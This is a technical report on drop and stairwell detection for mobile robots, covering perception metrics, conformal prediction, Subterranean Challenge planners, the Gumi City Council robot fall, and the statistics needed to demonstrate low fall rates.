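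Conventional correlation stereo matches small patches between two images. It struggles on a plain floor, where many patches look alike, and taking more pictures of the same floor would not help. Murarka and colleagues compared this method with one that first divides the images into regions of similar colour. Murarka and Kuipers (2009), in *A Stereo Vision Based Mapping Algorithm for Detecting Inclines, Drop-offs, and Obstacles*, then built three-dimensional maps from stereo data and fitted planes to divide them into flat surfaces. Fitting a plane to many points reduces noise, as averaging does, but it cannot correct points that are all wrong in the same direction.

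Singhani used a single camera and a neural network that labels every pixel as free space or obstacle, with drops counting as obstacles. He trained it on a small set of labelled images, which he varied by blurring, brightening, rotating and stretching them. The network processed 55.6 images a second on a small onboard computer. At 1 m/s, a robot would travel less than 2 cm between images.

Singhani reports a mean intersection over union of 94.9% on his validation images. For each label, this measure divides the number of pixels that both the network and the human labeller gave that label by the number that at least one of them did, then averages the results for the two labels. Singhani judges this accurate enough for navigation, but does not state how many images he used or how many drops the network missed.

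A high score is compatible with missing every drop. The images measure 224 by 224 pixels, or 50,176 in all. Suppose half of each image is free space and the network's only mistake is to label an opening of 1,300 pixels as floor. The scores for the two labels are then

25,088/26,388 = 95.1% and 23,788/25,088 = 94.8%,

with a mean of about 94.9%. An opening of that size is 36 pixels square, which could be a stairwell a few metres away. Singhani's network probably made most of its errors along the borders of objects, where they matter less, but the score can't show this. A safety test has to count drops instead of pixels.

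The robot's map can also omit a drop that the network has labelled correctly. One of Singhani's methods for transferring the labels to the map draws vertical lines across the image and records where each line first meets an obstacle, so it misses a narrow hole between two lines. His most successful method draws the lines outwards from the bottom centre of the image, but it can still leave out part of an obstacle's border.

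### How thresholds trade misses for false alarms

A large dump truck on a building site has to distinguish rough ground from objects standing on it. *Autoware in Construction* (Otsuki, Emmey and colleagues, 2026) describes adapting Autoware, open-source software for self-driving vehicles, to such a truck. Autoware's usual filter classifies laser points as ground or objects by comparing slopes and heights with fixed thresholds. It mistook uneven ground for obstacles with one set of thresholds, and small obstacles such as rocks for ground with the other.

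The floor sensor described earlier, with a standard deviation of 1 cm, has the same problem.

| The robot stops when a reading exceeds | False alarms on flat floor | Missed steps 4 cm deep |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cm | 16% | 0.1% |
| 2 cm | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 3 cm | 0.1% | 16% |

Only better data or a better method reduces both kinds of error. Otsuki and colleagues tried another program, GSeg3D, which correctly separated a mannequin, a vehicle and vegetation from uneven ground in the scene they show. They give no error rates, and they list holes, trenches and drop-offs among the hazards the system should detect in future.

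The trials also involved airborne dust, which behaves more like noise than like a deceptive surface because the cloud moves and thins. A laser pulse may return two echoes, one from the dust and a later one from the ground behind it. The scans retained more of the ground when the scanner was set to keep the last echo rather than the strongest.

Dust echoes are usually weak, so the researchers also filter out weak echoes, but only after the software has identified the ground. Some echoes from ground behind the dust are weak too, and deleting them earlier would make the ground estimate unstable. On a robot that follows the confirmed-floor rule, deleting those echoes would also cause needless stops.

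### Terrain that robots misread in recent trials

A false alarm can do more harm if the robot responds by changing its posture than if it just stops. Číhala, Sarga and colleagues (2026), in *Mapless, Stabilizing, and Anti-Stuck Flipper Control for Articulated Tracked Robots*, tested a robot with four movable tracks, called flippers, on a log hidden in tall grass. The laser scanner measured the top of the grass, so the map showed the gap that the log had made in the grass but not the log itself. The controller classified the gap as a drop and lowered the front flippers to climb down. They slid under the log, and the robot got stuck.

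The researchers' own controller, which uses no map, kept the robot's body level and crossed the log. The comparison was a demonstration on one obstacle, and a robot without a map would not have detected a real drop in advance. The other controller's failure matters because it was following a reasonable rule for descending a step. Stopping to look again would have been safer than preparing to descend.

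Číhala and colleagues also compared the robot's maps with accurate ones as it climbed a pallet. The peak map error was five times higher on the real robot than in simulation, and the share of map cells wrong by more than 10 cm was 15 times higher. A drop detector tested only in simulation may therefore do much worse on a real machine.

A map can also misplace the far side of a drop. *UniPoint* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested two systems on a 1.75 m tall humanoid robot stepping across gaps. One built a map of ground heights from a single forward-facing laser scanner. The other built no map and sent points from an all-round scanner and two depth cameras to the network that controls the robot's legs.

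| Test | Map from one forward scanner | Combined sensors, no map |
|---|---|---|
| 50 cm gap | 16 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| 100 cm gap | 4 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Stepping stones | 2 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

In a failure at the 100 cm gap, the map showed the far side as only a thin strip, and the robot's front foot landed on its outer rim. The researchers attribute such errors to sparse scans and to drift in the robot's estimate of its own movement.

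With only 20 trials, the true success rates at the wide gap could be from about 6% to 44% for the map and from 56% to 94% for the combined sensors. These ranges do not overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But the two systems differed in their sensors and in their use of a map, and these trials alone do not separate the two effects. In simulation, a robot that received ground heights directly, without building a map, crossed gaps in 94.5% of attempts, which suggests that building the map was the difficult part.

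Li and colleagues also covered the all-round scanner with a white bag. Using only its depth cameras, the robot still walked up and down stairs and climbed a 40 cm platform. In a simulated test on four difficult types of terrain, removing a random 25% of the points reduced the success rate from about 94% to 81%. Random losses leave some points on every part of the floor, but a black mat could remove all the points where the robot is about to step.

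Yuan, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *REASAN*, trained a four-legged robot in simulation to avoid obstacles. In four real-world tests lasting nearly 14 minutes in total, it hit nothing. It avoided people, although none had appeared in its training data, so an unfamiliar object does not always cause an error. But it fell over when a small box hanging from a rod approached quickly from behind and above. The training had included no small overhanging objects, and the laser scanner also works poorly with fast movement, so either or both could have caused the fall.

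The robot avoided obstacles as low as 0.34 m, although it had trained only with obstacles at least 0.5 m high. It failed to avoid a 0.3 m obstacle because its scanner could not detect it. More training would have helped the software recognise more of what the scanner detected, but only another sensor could have detected the lower obstacle.

REASAN is also a poor basis for avoiding drops. It represents the surroundings as 180 horizontal distances to the nearest obstacles, so an open stairwell with no railing would look like free space. Adding stairwells to the training data would not help unless the researchers also changed this representation.

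### From an error rate to missed drops

Suppose a detector misses a drop on one approach in 1,000, and the delivery robot approaches 50 edges a day. The detector will miss one drop every 20 days on average. The chance of at least one miss in the first 20 days, or 1,000 approaches, is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, which is about 63%. A detector that catches 99.9% of drops is therefore not good enough to be the only protection at a stairwell.

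If a second sensor has the same miss rate and fails independently, both miss the same edge only once in a million approaches, or once in 20,000 days. For a miss rate *p*, of which a share *β* comes from conditions that defeat both sensors, the rate of double misses is approximately

*βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)².

| Share of misses from conditions that defeat both sensors | Average time between double misses |
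|---|---|
| 0% | 20,000 days (55 years) |
| 1% | 1,800 days (5 years) |
| 10% | 200 days |
| 50% | 40 days |
| 100% | 20 days |

The two sensors can miss the same edge unexpectedly often even if no shared cause makes them fail at the same moment. Suppose that one of the 50 edges is on a glossy landing, where each sensor misses one time in 20, and that neither sensor misses any other edge. Each sensor still misses one approach in 1,000 overall. If their misses on the landing are independent, both fail there one time in 400. At one visit a day, that is a double miss every 400 days on average, 50 times as often as the overall miss rates suggest.

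The second sensor also adds false alarms. If either sensor can stop the robot and each gives a false alarm on 1% of floor patches, the robot stops on nearly 2% of them.

Showing that a miss rate is low takes many trials. If a robot completes *n* independent approaches without a miss, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. A tester therefore needs about 3,000 approaches without a miss to support a claim that the miss rate is at most one in 1,000, and about three million for a rate of one in a million.

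Those approaches also have to cover the conditions in which the robot will work. If all 3,000 take place at one dry, well-lit staircase, they establish the miss rate only for that staircase. Ten approaches to each of 300 staircases would show much more about staircases. Neither test would show what the software does at a floor hatch or grating the testers left out.

### Conformal prediction

Testers can use conformal prediction to turn a set of test errors into a rule with a stated probability of being right. It works with any software, including a neural network whose confidence levels are not true probabilities. For the delivery robot, the steps might be as follows.

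1. Testers take the robot to 99 stairwells and record the confidence that its software gives to "drop" at each.
2. They sort the 99 numbers from lowest to highest.
3. To detect at least 95% of stairwells, they choose the fifth lowest number. Suppose it is 0.04.
4. From then on, the robot stops wherever its confidence in "drop" is at least 0.04.

This works because a hundredth stairwell, sampled in the same way as the others, is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. The robot misses the stairwell only if it ranks among the lowest five, which has a probability of 5%. The robot will stop even when the software assigns 0.96 to "floor", because the tests showed that such confidence is sometimes wrong. The 2012 confidence formula had no such check against real hazards.

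The 95% is an average over possible sets of 99 stairwells. For nine out of ten such sets, the true detection rate would be between about 91% and 98%. Raising the target to 99.9% would take at least 999 stairwells. The method also does not limit false alarms. If 10% of ordinary floor patches score 0.04 or more, the robot will stop at that 10% too.

*CPNav* (2026) uses conformal prediction to choose movements for a robot searching for an object in unseen environments. A vision-language model scores the possible actions, and calibration determines which actions stay in the set that guides the robot.

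In *Perceive With Confidence*, Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024) set a safety margin in metres for a robot whose software drew boxes around the chairs it detected. Some boxes were too small or in the wrong place. For each of about 400 calibration rooms, the researchers calculated the smallest margin that would make the boxes cover every chair from every position they sampled. They sorted these margins and chose one large enough to cover the chairs in a new room with a probability of 85%. They also allowed for an unlucky choice of calibration rooms, so that the 85% would hold with 99% confidence.

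The margin was 0.73 m when the researchers used the worst error across the robot's positions. When they averaged the errors instead, the margin fell to 0.02 m, but the guarantee no longer held. A robot with new margins takes different routes, so it sees chairs from positions where its software may do worse. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) identifies a similar problem in groups of robots, where updating the safety margins changes the robots' behaviour and may invalidate the guarantee.

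With a margin of 0.73 m on every side, two chairs 1.4 m apart appear to leave no way through. The software therefore treats a place as occupied only if every view so far has marked it as occupied, so the blocked area shrinks as the robot moves.

The researchers then tested a real four-legged robot in 30 arrangements of chairs, using the margin they had calculated in simulation. It was safe in 27 (90%). With the 0.02 m margin, it hit a chair in half of its runs. The 27 safe runs are consistent with the promised 85%, but 30 trials are too few to confirm it, since the true rate could be anywhere from about 73% to 98%.

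A probability of 85% would be far too low for drops. It would also apply to each building rather than to each approach to a drop, so the robot could misread something in up to 15 buildings out of 100, and it might misread the same staircase on every trip.

Conformal prediction also deals with errors that have no size in metres, such as missing a stairwell completely. Suppose this happens in 12 of 400 calibration buildings. The testers record an infinite margin for those 12 and finite margins for the other 388. For a 95% guarantee they need the 381st smallest margin, which is finite. For 99% they need the 397th, which is infinite, so no finite margin would be enough and the designer has to improve the software or add another sensor.

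### When the new building is different

The calculation assumes that the calibration scenes and the new scene are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change the probabilities. In practice, the new building has to come from the same population as the calibration buildings. This is hard to justify for a robot meant for unknown environments, because nobody knows which population its next building belongs to.

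Suppose testers calibrate the robot in ordinary offices for a success rate of 95%. The manufacturer sells it to a wider group of customers, and 10% of their buildings have metal-grating floors on which the software always fails. The success rate falls to 0.9 × 95% = 85.5% across all buildings and is zero in the ones with gratings. Adding another 1,000 ordinary offices to the calibration set would not change either figure.

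In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) write that guarantees from conformal prediction "collapse" when conditions change. They widen the margin enough to cover any new distribution within a chosen statistical distance of the old one. To keep the margin from becoming too wide, they also have the robot observe a quantity such as traffic density and use a generative model to produce calibration data for the observed value.

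In their simulations with moving obstacles, this method was safer than using one fixed set of calibration data. The method suits changes that a designer can anticipate and measure, which for drops might include changes in lighting or floor colour. However, the designer still has to choose how large a change to allow for, and measurements from the old buildings cannot establish how different an unseen building will be.

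*Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026) presents a method for predicting how a robot will move, with a guarantee that covers unseen environments if they look similar to those used for calibration. Requiring a similar appearance is less demanding than requiring calibration on site, which, according to the paper, can expose the robot to unnecessary risk. But a similar appearance is not enough for drops, since a black mat and an open hatch may look much alike.

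Other methods adjust the margin while the robot works. *CoCoNav* (2026), on robots moving through crowds, notes that ordinary calibration is not designed to follow errors that change over time. CoCoNav raises or lowers its thresholds in response to recent errors, which limits the average error rate over a long run. This is useful for predicting where people will walk, because the robot can check each prediction a moment later and most errors do no harm. At a stairwell, the robot would detect a miss by falling, and a low average error rate afterwards would not undo the fall.

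## What field trials and accidents show

A field trial tests a robot's sensors, software, brakes and wheels or legs together, in a place that nobody has arranged to suit the robot, whereas perception tests examine only one part. Several detailed accounts of robots near drops come from the Subterranean Challenge, launched in 2018 by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. Each team sent robots into an underground course it had not seen, to find objects such as backpacks and phones. One person could supervise the robots, but radio contact was poor, so they made most decisions alone. The final took place in Louisville, Kentucky, in September 2021, on a purpose-built course that combined tunnels, caves and a mock subway station.

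Teams scored points only by exploring, so they had good reason to take risks that the manager of an office building would refuse.

### Virtual surfaces

Steep ramps and cliffs look alike from a distance. A team from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, wanted its robots to use the ramps without driving off the cliffs. Its method, described in *Virtual Surfaces and Attitude Aware Planning and Behaviours for Negative Obstacle Navigation*, starts from the gentlest slope that the ground the robot can't see could have.

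1. The software divides the space around the robot into 10 cm cubes. It marks a cube as occupied if the laser has hit something there, as free if beams have passed through, and otherwise as unobserved.
2. In each vertical column, it looks for an occupied cube with enough room above it for the robot. If there is none, it places a virtual surface at a free cube that has an unobserved cube directly below.
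3. The real ground cannot be higher than this, because a beam has passed through the free cube. The virtual surface is therefore the best case.
4. The route planner treats the virtual surface as ground unless it is already too steep for the robot.
5. As the robot approaches, its sensor can see further down past the edge, and the virtual surface gets steeper. Eventually the scanner observes a passable slope, or the surface becomes too steep and the software marks its upper edge as "fatal", meaning impassable.

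The arithmetic is the same as for descending stairs. When the sensor is at height *H* and a horizontal distance *R* from the edge, the virtual surface slopes down at arctan(*H*/*R*). Suppose the delivery robot, with its sensor at 0.5 m, is allowed to use ramps of up to 10°.

| Distance from sensor to edge | Slope of the virtual surface | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 5.7° | Possibly passable |
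| 3 m | 9.5° | Possibly passable |
| 2 m | 14° | Impassable |
| 1 m | 27° | Impassable |

The decision changes 0.5/tan 10°, or about 2.8 m, from the edge, although the stairs come into view only at 0.8 m. At 2.8 m the robot can already tell that any ground beyond the edge is too steep. Even with a reaction time of 2 s, it needs 2.5 m to stop, so it would stop 0.3 m before the edge. This works only if the beams that pass over the edge hit something and return.

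A robot that can handle steeper slopes has to get closer to an edge before its software can tell a drop from a slope it could descend. With the same sensor height and a limit of 45°, the software could not rule out a slope within that limit until the sensor was 0.5 m from the edge. The climbing ability of CSIRO's robots therefore made drops more dangerous for them.

### Behaviours that back up the planner

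The planner's paths were not always safe, and the robots did not always follow them exactly, so the CSIRO team added simple behaviours that run in parallel. Each behaviour continuously checks whether it can handle the current situation, and the highest-priority one that can handle it takes control.

| Behaviour | When it can act | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Path follow | There is a path and the robot is not tilting too far | Drives along the path |
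| Orientation correction | The robot is tilting too far | Corrects the tilt before the robot tips over |
| Decollide | The planner finds no path, for example because it has marked ground under the robot as fatal | Moves the robot to a nearby spot where planning works |

Orientation correction responds to tilt, so it can help on a slope that gradually gets steeper. At a sharp edge, a robot may not tilt until its centre of mass has passed the edge, which is too late to prevent a fall.

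### Results in caves and in simulation

In the Chillagoe-Mungana Caves, the team gave a robot a goal beyond the foot of a cliff. The planner's first path led straight off the top. As the robot approached, the virtual surface steepened until the software classified it as impassable. The robot then backed up and planned a route around the steepest part, along a passable slope. Another robot did much the same at the edge of a platform on a CSIRO test site. These are selected examples, and the team does not report the total number of approaches or failures.

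The team also compared three treatments of virtual surfaces in simulation. In one scenario, the robot faced a trench and succeeded if it did not fall in within 60 seconds. In the other, it had to find and descend a hidden ramp. The team ran each treatment ten times in each scenario.

| Treatment of unseen ground | Trench | Ramp | Average time on the ramp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best case, revised on approach | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 27.1 s |
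| Always impassable | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | Time ran out |
| Always passable | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 25.4 s |

When the robot treated all unseen ground as passable, it went into the trench after about five seconds. It could never observe the vertical wall below the edge, so no measurement corrected the mistake. The revised best case avoided the trench and took only 1.7 s longer on the ramp.

Ten successes in ten runs are consistent with a true success rate as low as 74%, at 95% confidence. The simulation was also a poor test of whether a robot would slide, because the ground was smooth and the vehicle model left out mechanical dynamics.

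In many field tests, the robot ended up on a slope that it could not move across without sliding towards the drop. This happened most easily where the ground steepened gradually, as it does near the top of a dome. The CSIRO team recommends that the robot approach straight down the slope, so that it can reverse out, and then stop to wait for new measurements. Waiting would also allow for the several seconds the map took to show how steep a drop was.

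The planner had another weakness at edges. When it could not reach a goal, it returned a path to the nearest reachable point. If the goal is at the bottom of a cliff, that point may be right at the top edge. The team suggests choosing a safer stopping place that is about as useful.

### Where to explore and where to step

The near miss at the subway platform that *ArtPlanner* describes arose from the same problem. CERBERUS, the team that won the final, used one planner to choose where to explore and another, ArtPlanner, to choose where its four-legged robots would walk. The exploration planner used a coarse map of 20 cm cubes and no safety margin. It could place part of a route in mid-air if the space below was unobserved, which is why it planned a route above the train tracks.

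ArtPlanner was stricter, using a map with 4 cm cells and requiring ground within reach of all four legs. CERBERUS also used virtual surfaces, but only where they were higher than the robot's sensors, which were about half a metre above the ground. This helped one robot climb a rough ramp in the cave section, where its map was full of holes. The researchers judged virtual surfaces below sensor height too risky because a cliff would look like a gentle slope until the robot was very close.

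The safety threshold kept the robot back from the platform edge. To apply it, the software marks the ground on the map that is safe to step on, then trims a strip from the border of that area. This works even when the drop doesn't appear on the map, because the software doesn't need to know what lies beyond the border. Before trimming, the software expands the safe area slightly to remove small unsafe patches, so that rails the robots could step over don't get wide margins. A hole small enough to disappear in that step would get no margin.

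The University of Colorado's team, which came third, was more cautious still. The planner in *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* checks for mapped ground directly beneath each position it evaluates, which is close to the rule "move only onto confirmed floor". Its scanner covered only 16.5° below the horizontal and missed descending stairs, so the researchers suggest a wider view or having the Spot robot lean forward. A lean of about 16° would bring a 32° staircase within the scanner's range of angles.

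The Colorado robots were less cautious once their software had labelled something as stairs. The software scores each cube of the map by the logarithm of the odds that it belongs to a staircase. A detection adds 4.60, but the score is capped at 3.48, and each look without a detection subtracts 0.04. Starting from even odds, one detection raises the probability to 97%, and 87 looks without a detection bring it back to 50%. If enough cubes under the robot are labelled as stairs, the planner accepts the position whatever the change in height. The team chose these scoring values to avoid missing real stairs, and it reports no accident caused by them. But one false detection at a platform edge could disable the planner's height check there for some time, leaving the robot dependent on Spot's built-in obstacle avoidance.

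In CSIRO's simulation, the strict treatment failed on the ramp because the robot never went to look at it. A designer can avoid this by having the software use virtual surfaces to decide which edges are worth inspecting, while the wheels stay on confirmed floor. The robot approaches, stops short of the edge and looks over it. It must still make a detour to each promising edge, and it still cannot confirm a slope so steep that the surface is hidden from the top.

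ArtPlanner guided four robots for 90 minutes in the deciding run without a planning failure. But it rejected a usable route down the stairs to the subway station, because the team had kept an older, well-tested neural network that rated stairs as too risky.

One robot also got stuck on a scaffolding pole for about 20 seconds. The planner's route switched from one side of the pole to the other, and the robot started following each new path up to half a second late. It came so close that its sensors could no longer detect the pole. The pole disappeared from the map, and the planner then drew paths straight through it. Every path before that had been safe. At 0.9 m/s, the robots' speed, a robot travels 0.45 m in half a second, so the same delay beside a platform could use up a margin that looks generous on the map. The team discovered the delay only when it later analysed its recorded data.

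### The fall at Gumi City Council

The delivery robot at Gumi City Council in South Korea had been carrying documents and taking the lift between floors by itself since August 2023. It was crossing the second floor when it suddenly drove towards the nearby stairs, fell about 2 m and stopped working. Witnesses had seen it spinning in place just beforehand. Reports conflict on when it fell, but the Asia Business Daily's *Silently Working Then Suddenly Rushing Down Stairs* gives about 4 p.m. on 20 June 2024.

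A city official said that staff monitored the robot remotely in real time. By the time the city announced the accident on 26 June, the manufacturer had taken the robot away for analysis, but nobody had established the cause.

The eyewitness account of the spinning fits three possible causes, each of which would need a different repair. The robot may have lost its position and been looking for landmarks, one wheel may have failed, or a faulty sensor may have reported obstacles on every side.

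The accident shows that neither the robot's safeguards, whatever they were, nor remote monitoring prevented a fall in ordinary use. A robot 2 m from the stairs and moving at 1 m/s reaches them in two seconds, which leaves a remote supervisor little time to notice and respond. A closed gate strong enough to hold the robot would have prevented the fall, whatever its cause.

A robot that uses the lift does not need the stairs for its mission, so this was a non-mission interaction. A fall could do more harm than the robot's walking pace suggests. If the 40 kg delivery robot fell 2 m, it would release about 785 joules, nearly 40 times its kinetic energy when driving at 1 m/s. The Asia Business Daily mentions no injuries.

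### The claim that robots fail 35 times more often on stairs

Robots that are meant to use stairs can also lose their balance on steps they have correctly detected. *A stair-climbing robot that catches itself when it falls* (Asia Research News, 2026), a press release from the Singapore University of Technology and Design, cites a multi-year field study which found that such robots fail at least 35 times more often on stairs than on level ground. Tech Briefs' *Making Stair-Climbing Robots Stay Upright* repeats the figure, but neither article gives the study's title, authors, date or method. *An Optical Flow- and Machine Learning-Based Fall Recognition Model* (2025), an earlier paper from the same laboratory, describes a constant risk of falling on stairs, but no title in its reference list mentions a multi-year field study.

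Nobody can tell what the number means without knowing the method. "Fail" could include getting stuck as well as falling, and the rate could be per hour, per metre or per attempt. If a robot travels at 1 m/s on the flat and 0.2 m/s on stairs, a ratio of 35 between hourly failure rates is a ratio of 175 between rates per metre, while a ratio of 35 between rates per metre is only 7 between hourly rates. The ratio would also depend on the types of robot and staircase.

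If robots fail 35 times as often per hour on stairs as elsewhere, a robot that spends 5% of its time on stairs has about 65% of its failures there. That would be a good reason to send it by lift. The ratio would not measure how often a delivery robot mistakes an open stairwell for floor, because the study covered robots built to use stairs.

Better-documented trials also show that stairs are difficult, but they don't give failure rates that can be compared. *Deploying COTS Legged Robot Platforms into a Heterogeneous Robot Team* (2021) found that two four-legged robots used stairs "with good reliability", while a tracked robot was unstable on them and could topple if its speed commands were imprecise. However, one of the legged robots slipped and fell on a sloping dirt road that the tracked robot managed.

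In *RPL* (2026), a humanoid completed a difficult course in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. Some failures occurred when a foot landed too near the side edge of a 1.2 m wide staircase, which the researchers attribute to small errors and drift in foot placement. Such a staircase has an unprotected drop along each side, so a robot can climb every step correctly and still step off the side.

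### Catching a robot that has started to fall

The Singapore researchers argue that preventing falls is not enough, since a person coming downstairs could still walk into a robot. They fitted a tracked robot with a three-jointed rear arm to brace it as it falls, and trained the arm's controller by trial and error in simulation. According to Asia Research News, the trained controller stopped the fall and steadied the robot in an average of 69.4% of simulated cases, compared with 38.6% for a hand-written controller, which often made the arm flail and the fall worse.

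A success rate of 69.4% would reduce uncontrolled falls to about a third. A robot that started to fall once every 1,000 hours would still have an uncontrolled fall about once every 3,300 hours. The researchers accept that the arm is too unreliable to be the only protection, and want to combine it with brakes and fall prevention. They had not yet tested the arm technique on a physical robot.

*SafeFall* (2025) reduces the damage when a humanoid falls, cutting peak contact forces by 68.3% compared with an unprotected fall. However, it works reliably only on flat or nearly flat ground, and its researchers say that falls from stairs and ledges are fundamentally different. Such systems currently offer the least protection where falls would be worst, and people still have to keep out of the way. Boston Dynamics' *Spot User Guide*, for example, forbids anyone to stand below the robot on stairs.

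### How many hours without a fall are enough

The limit of about 3/*n* for approaches without a miss has a counterpart for hours without a fall. Suppose that a robot falls at a constant average rate of *λ* per hour and that one fall doesn't make another more likely. The probability of no falls in *N* hours is then e^(−*λN*). To find the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible, set this probability to 5%:

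e^(−*λN*) = 0.05, so *λ* = ln 20/*N* ≈ 3/*N*.

ArtPlanner's 90 minutes without a planning failure are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a rate of up to 3/1.5 = 2 failures an hour. The record was impressive in a competition, but it is almost no evidence that such a robot could safely be left near a staircase for a year.

To show that a robot falls less than once in a million hours, its maker needs about three million hours without a fall. If each robot works 2,000 hours a year, that would take a fleet of 1,500 robots about a year, and a smaller fleet longer.

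| Robots in service | Time to reach three million hours |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,500 years |
| 100 | 15 years |
| 1,000 | 18 months |
| 10,000 | About 8 weeks |

A single fall during that period raises the requirement to about 4.7 million hours. Only a large fleet can accumulate that many hours, and by the time it has, the robots are already working among people.

The same limit applies to distance walked. Boston Dynamics' *Starting on the Right Foot with Reinforcement Learning* reports that Spot robots have walked over 250,000 km in total, and that this increases by nearly the Earth's circumference every three months. Three million hours of walking at 1 m/s is 10.8 million km, which would take the whole fleet roughly 70 years at the reported rate.

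The hours also have to be relevant. If 900 of 1,000 robots work in single-storey buildings, only 300,000 of the three million hours are evidence about stairs. For robots that work near stairs, the upper limit is then 10 falls per million hours instead of one. A software update can make older hours irrelevant too. If the maker changes the navigation software every three months, 1,000 robots accumulate only 500,000 hours with each version, which gives an upper limit of six falls per million hours.

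Testers can gather evidence faster by sending the robot to one edge after another. At 50 edges in an eight-hour day, the delivery robot makes 6.25 approaches an hour, so one fall in a million hours is one in 6.25 million approaches. A few weeks of tests could expose a detector that misses one drop in 1,000, but they could not confirm a rate of one fall in 6.25 million approaches.

### Accidents without a count of safe hours

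A fall rate is the number of falls divided by hours worked or kilometres travelled. The Gumi report records one fall but not how many hours similar robots worked safely, and Boston Dynamics gives a distance but no number of falls. Neither figure gives a rate on its own, and dividing one by the other would be meaningless because they concern different machines.

The Gumi robot's own hours aren't enough to estimate how often such robots fall. It made the news because it fell, and the robots that didn't fall have to be counted as well. If it worked eight hours every weekday from 1 August 2023, it fell after about 1,850 hours. If ten similar robots had worked as long with no other accident, the rate would be one fall in 18,500 hours. With 10,000 robots, it would be one in 18.5 million hours, and the news report is equally consistent with both rates.

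Unreported falls make the problem worse. The Gumi robot fell in a public building in front of witnesses, and a photograph circulated online. A robot that falls down an empty stairwell in a private warehouse may lead only to a repair bill. Suppose a maker's robots work two million hours in a year and their owners report four falls. The reported rate is two falls per million hours, but if owners report only one fall in five, the true rate is ten.

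Comparisons between makers can then mislead buyers. Suppose two makers' fleets work the same number of hours. One maker's robots record every fall automatically, and the maker publishes a total of eight. The other maker relies on owners to report falls and publishes a total of two, although its robots have fallen ten times. A buyer who compares the published totals will choose the robot that falls more often.

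A single accident can still disprove a claim that a robot cannot fall, and good records can reveal why it happened. CERBERUS's robots had logged their maps, paths and positions, so the team could trace the 20 seconds a robot spent against a scaffolding pole to a half-second delay. Witnesses to the Gumi accident could report only what the robot did, not what its sensors had measured or which command its motors had received.
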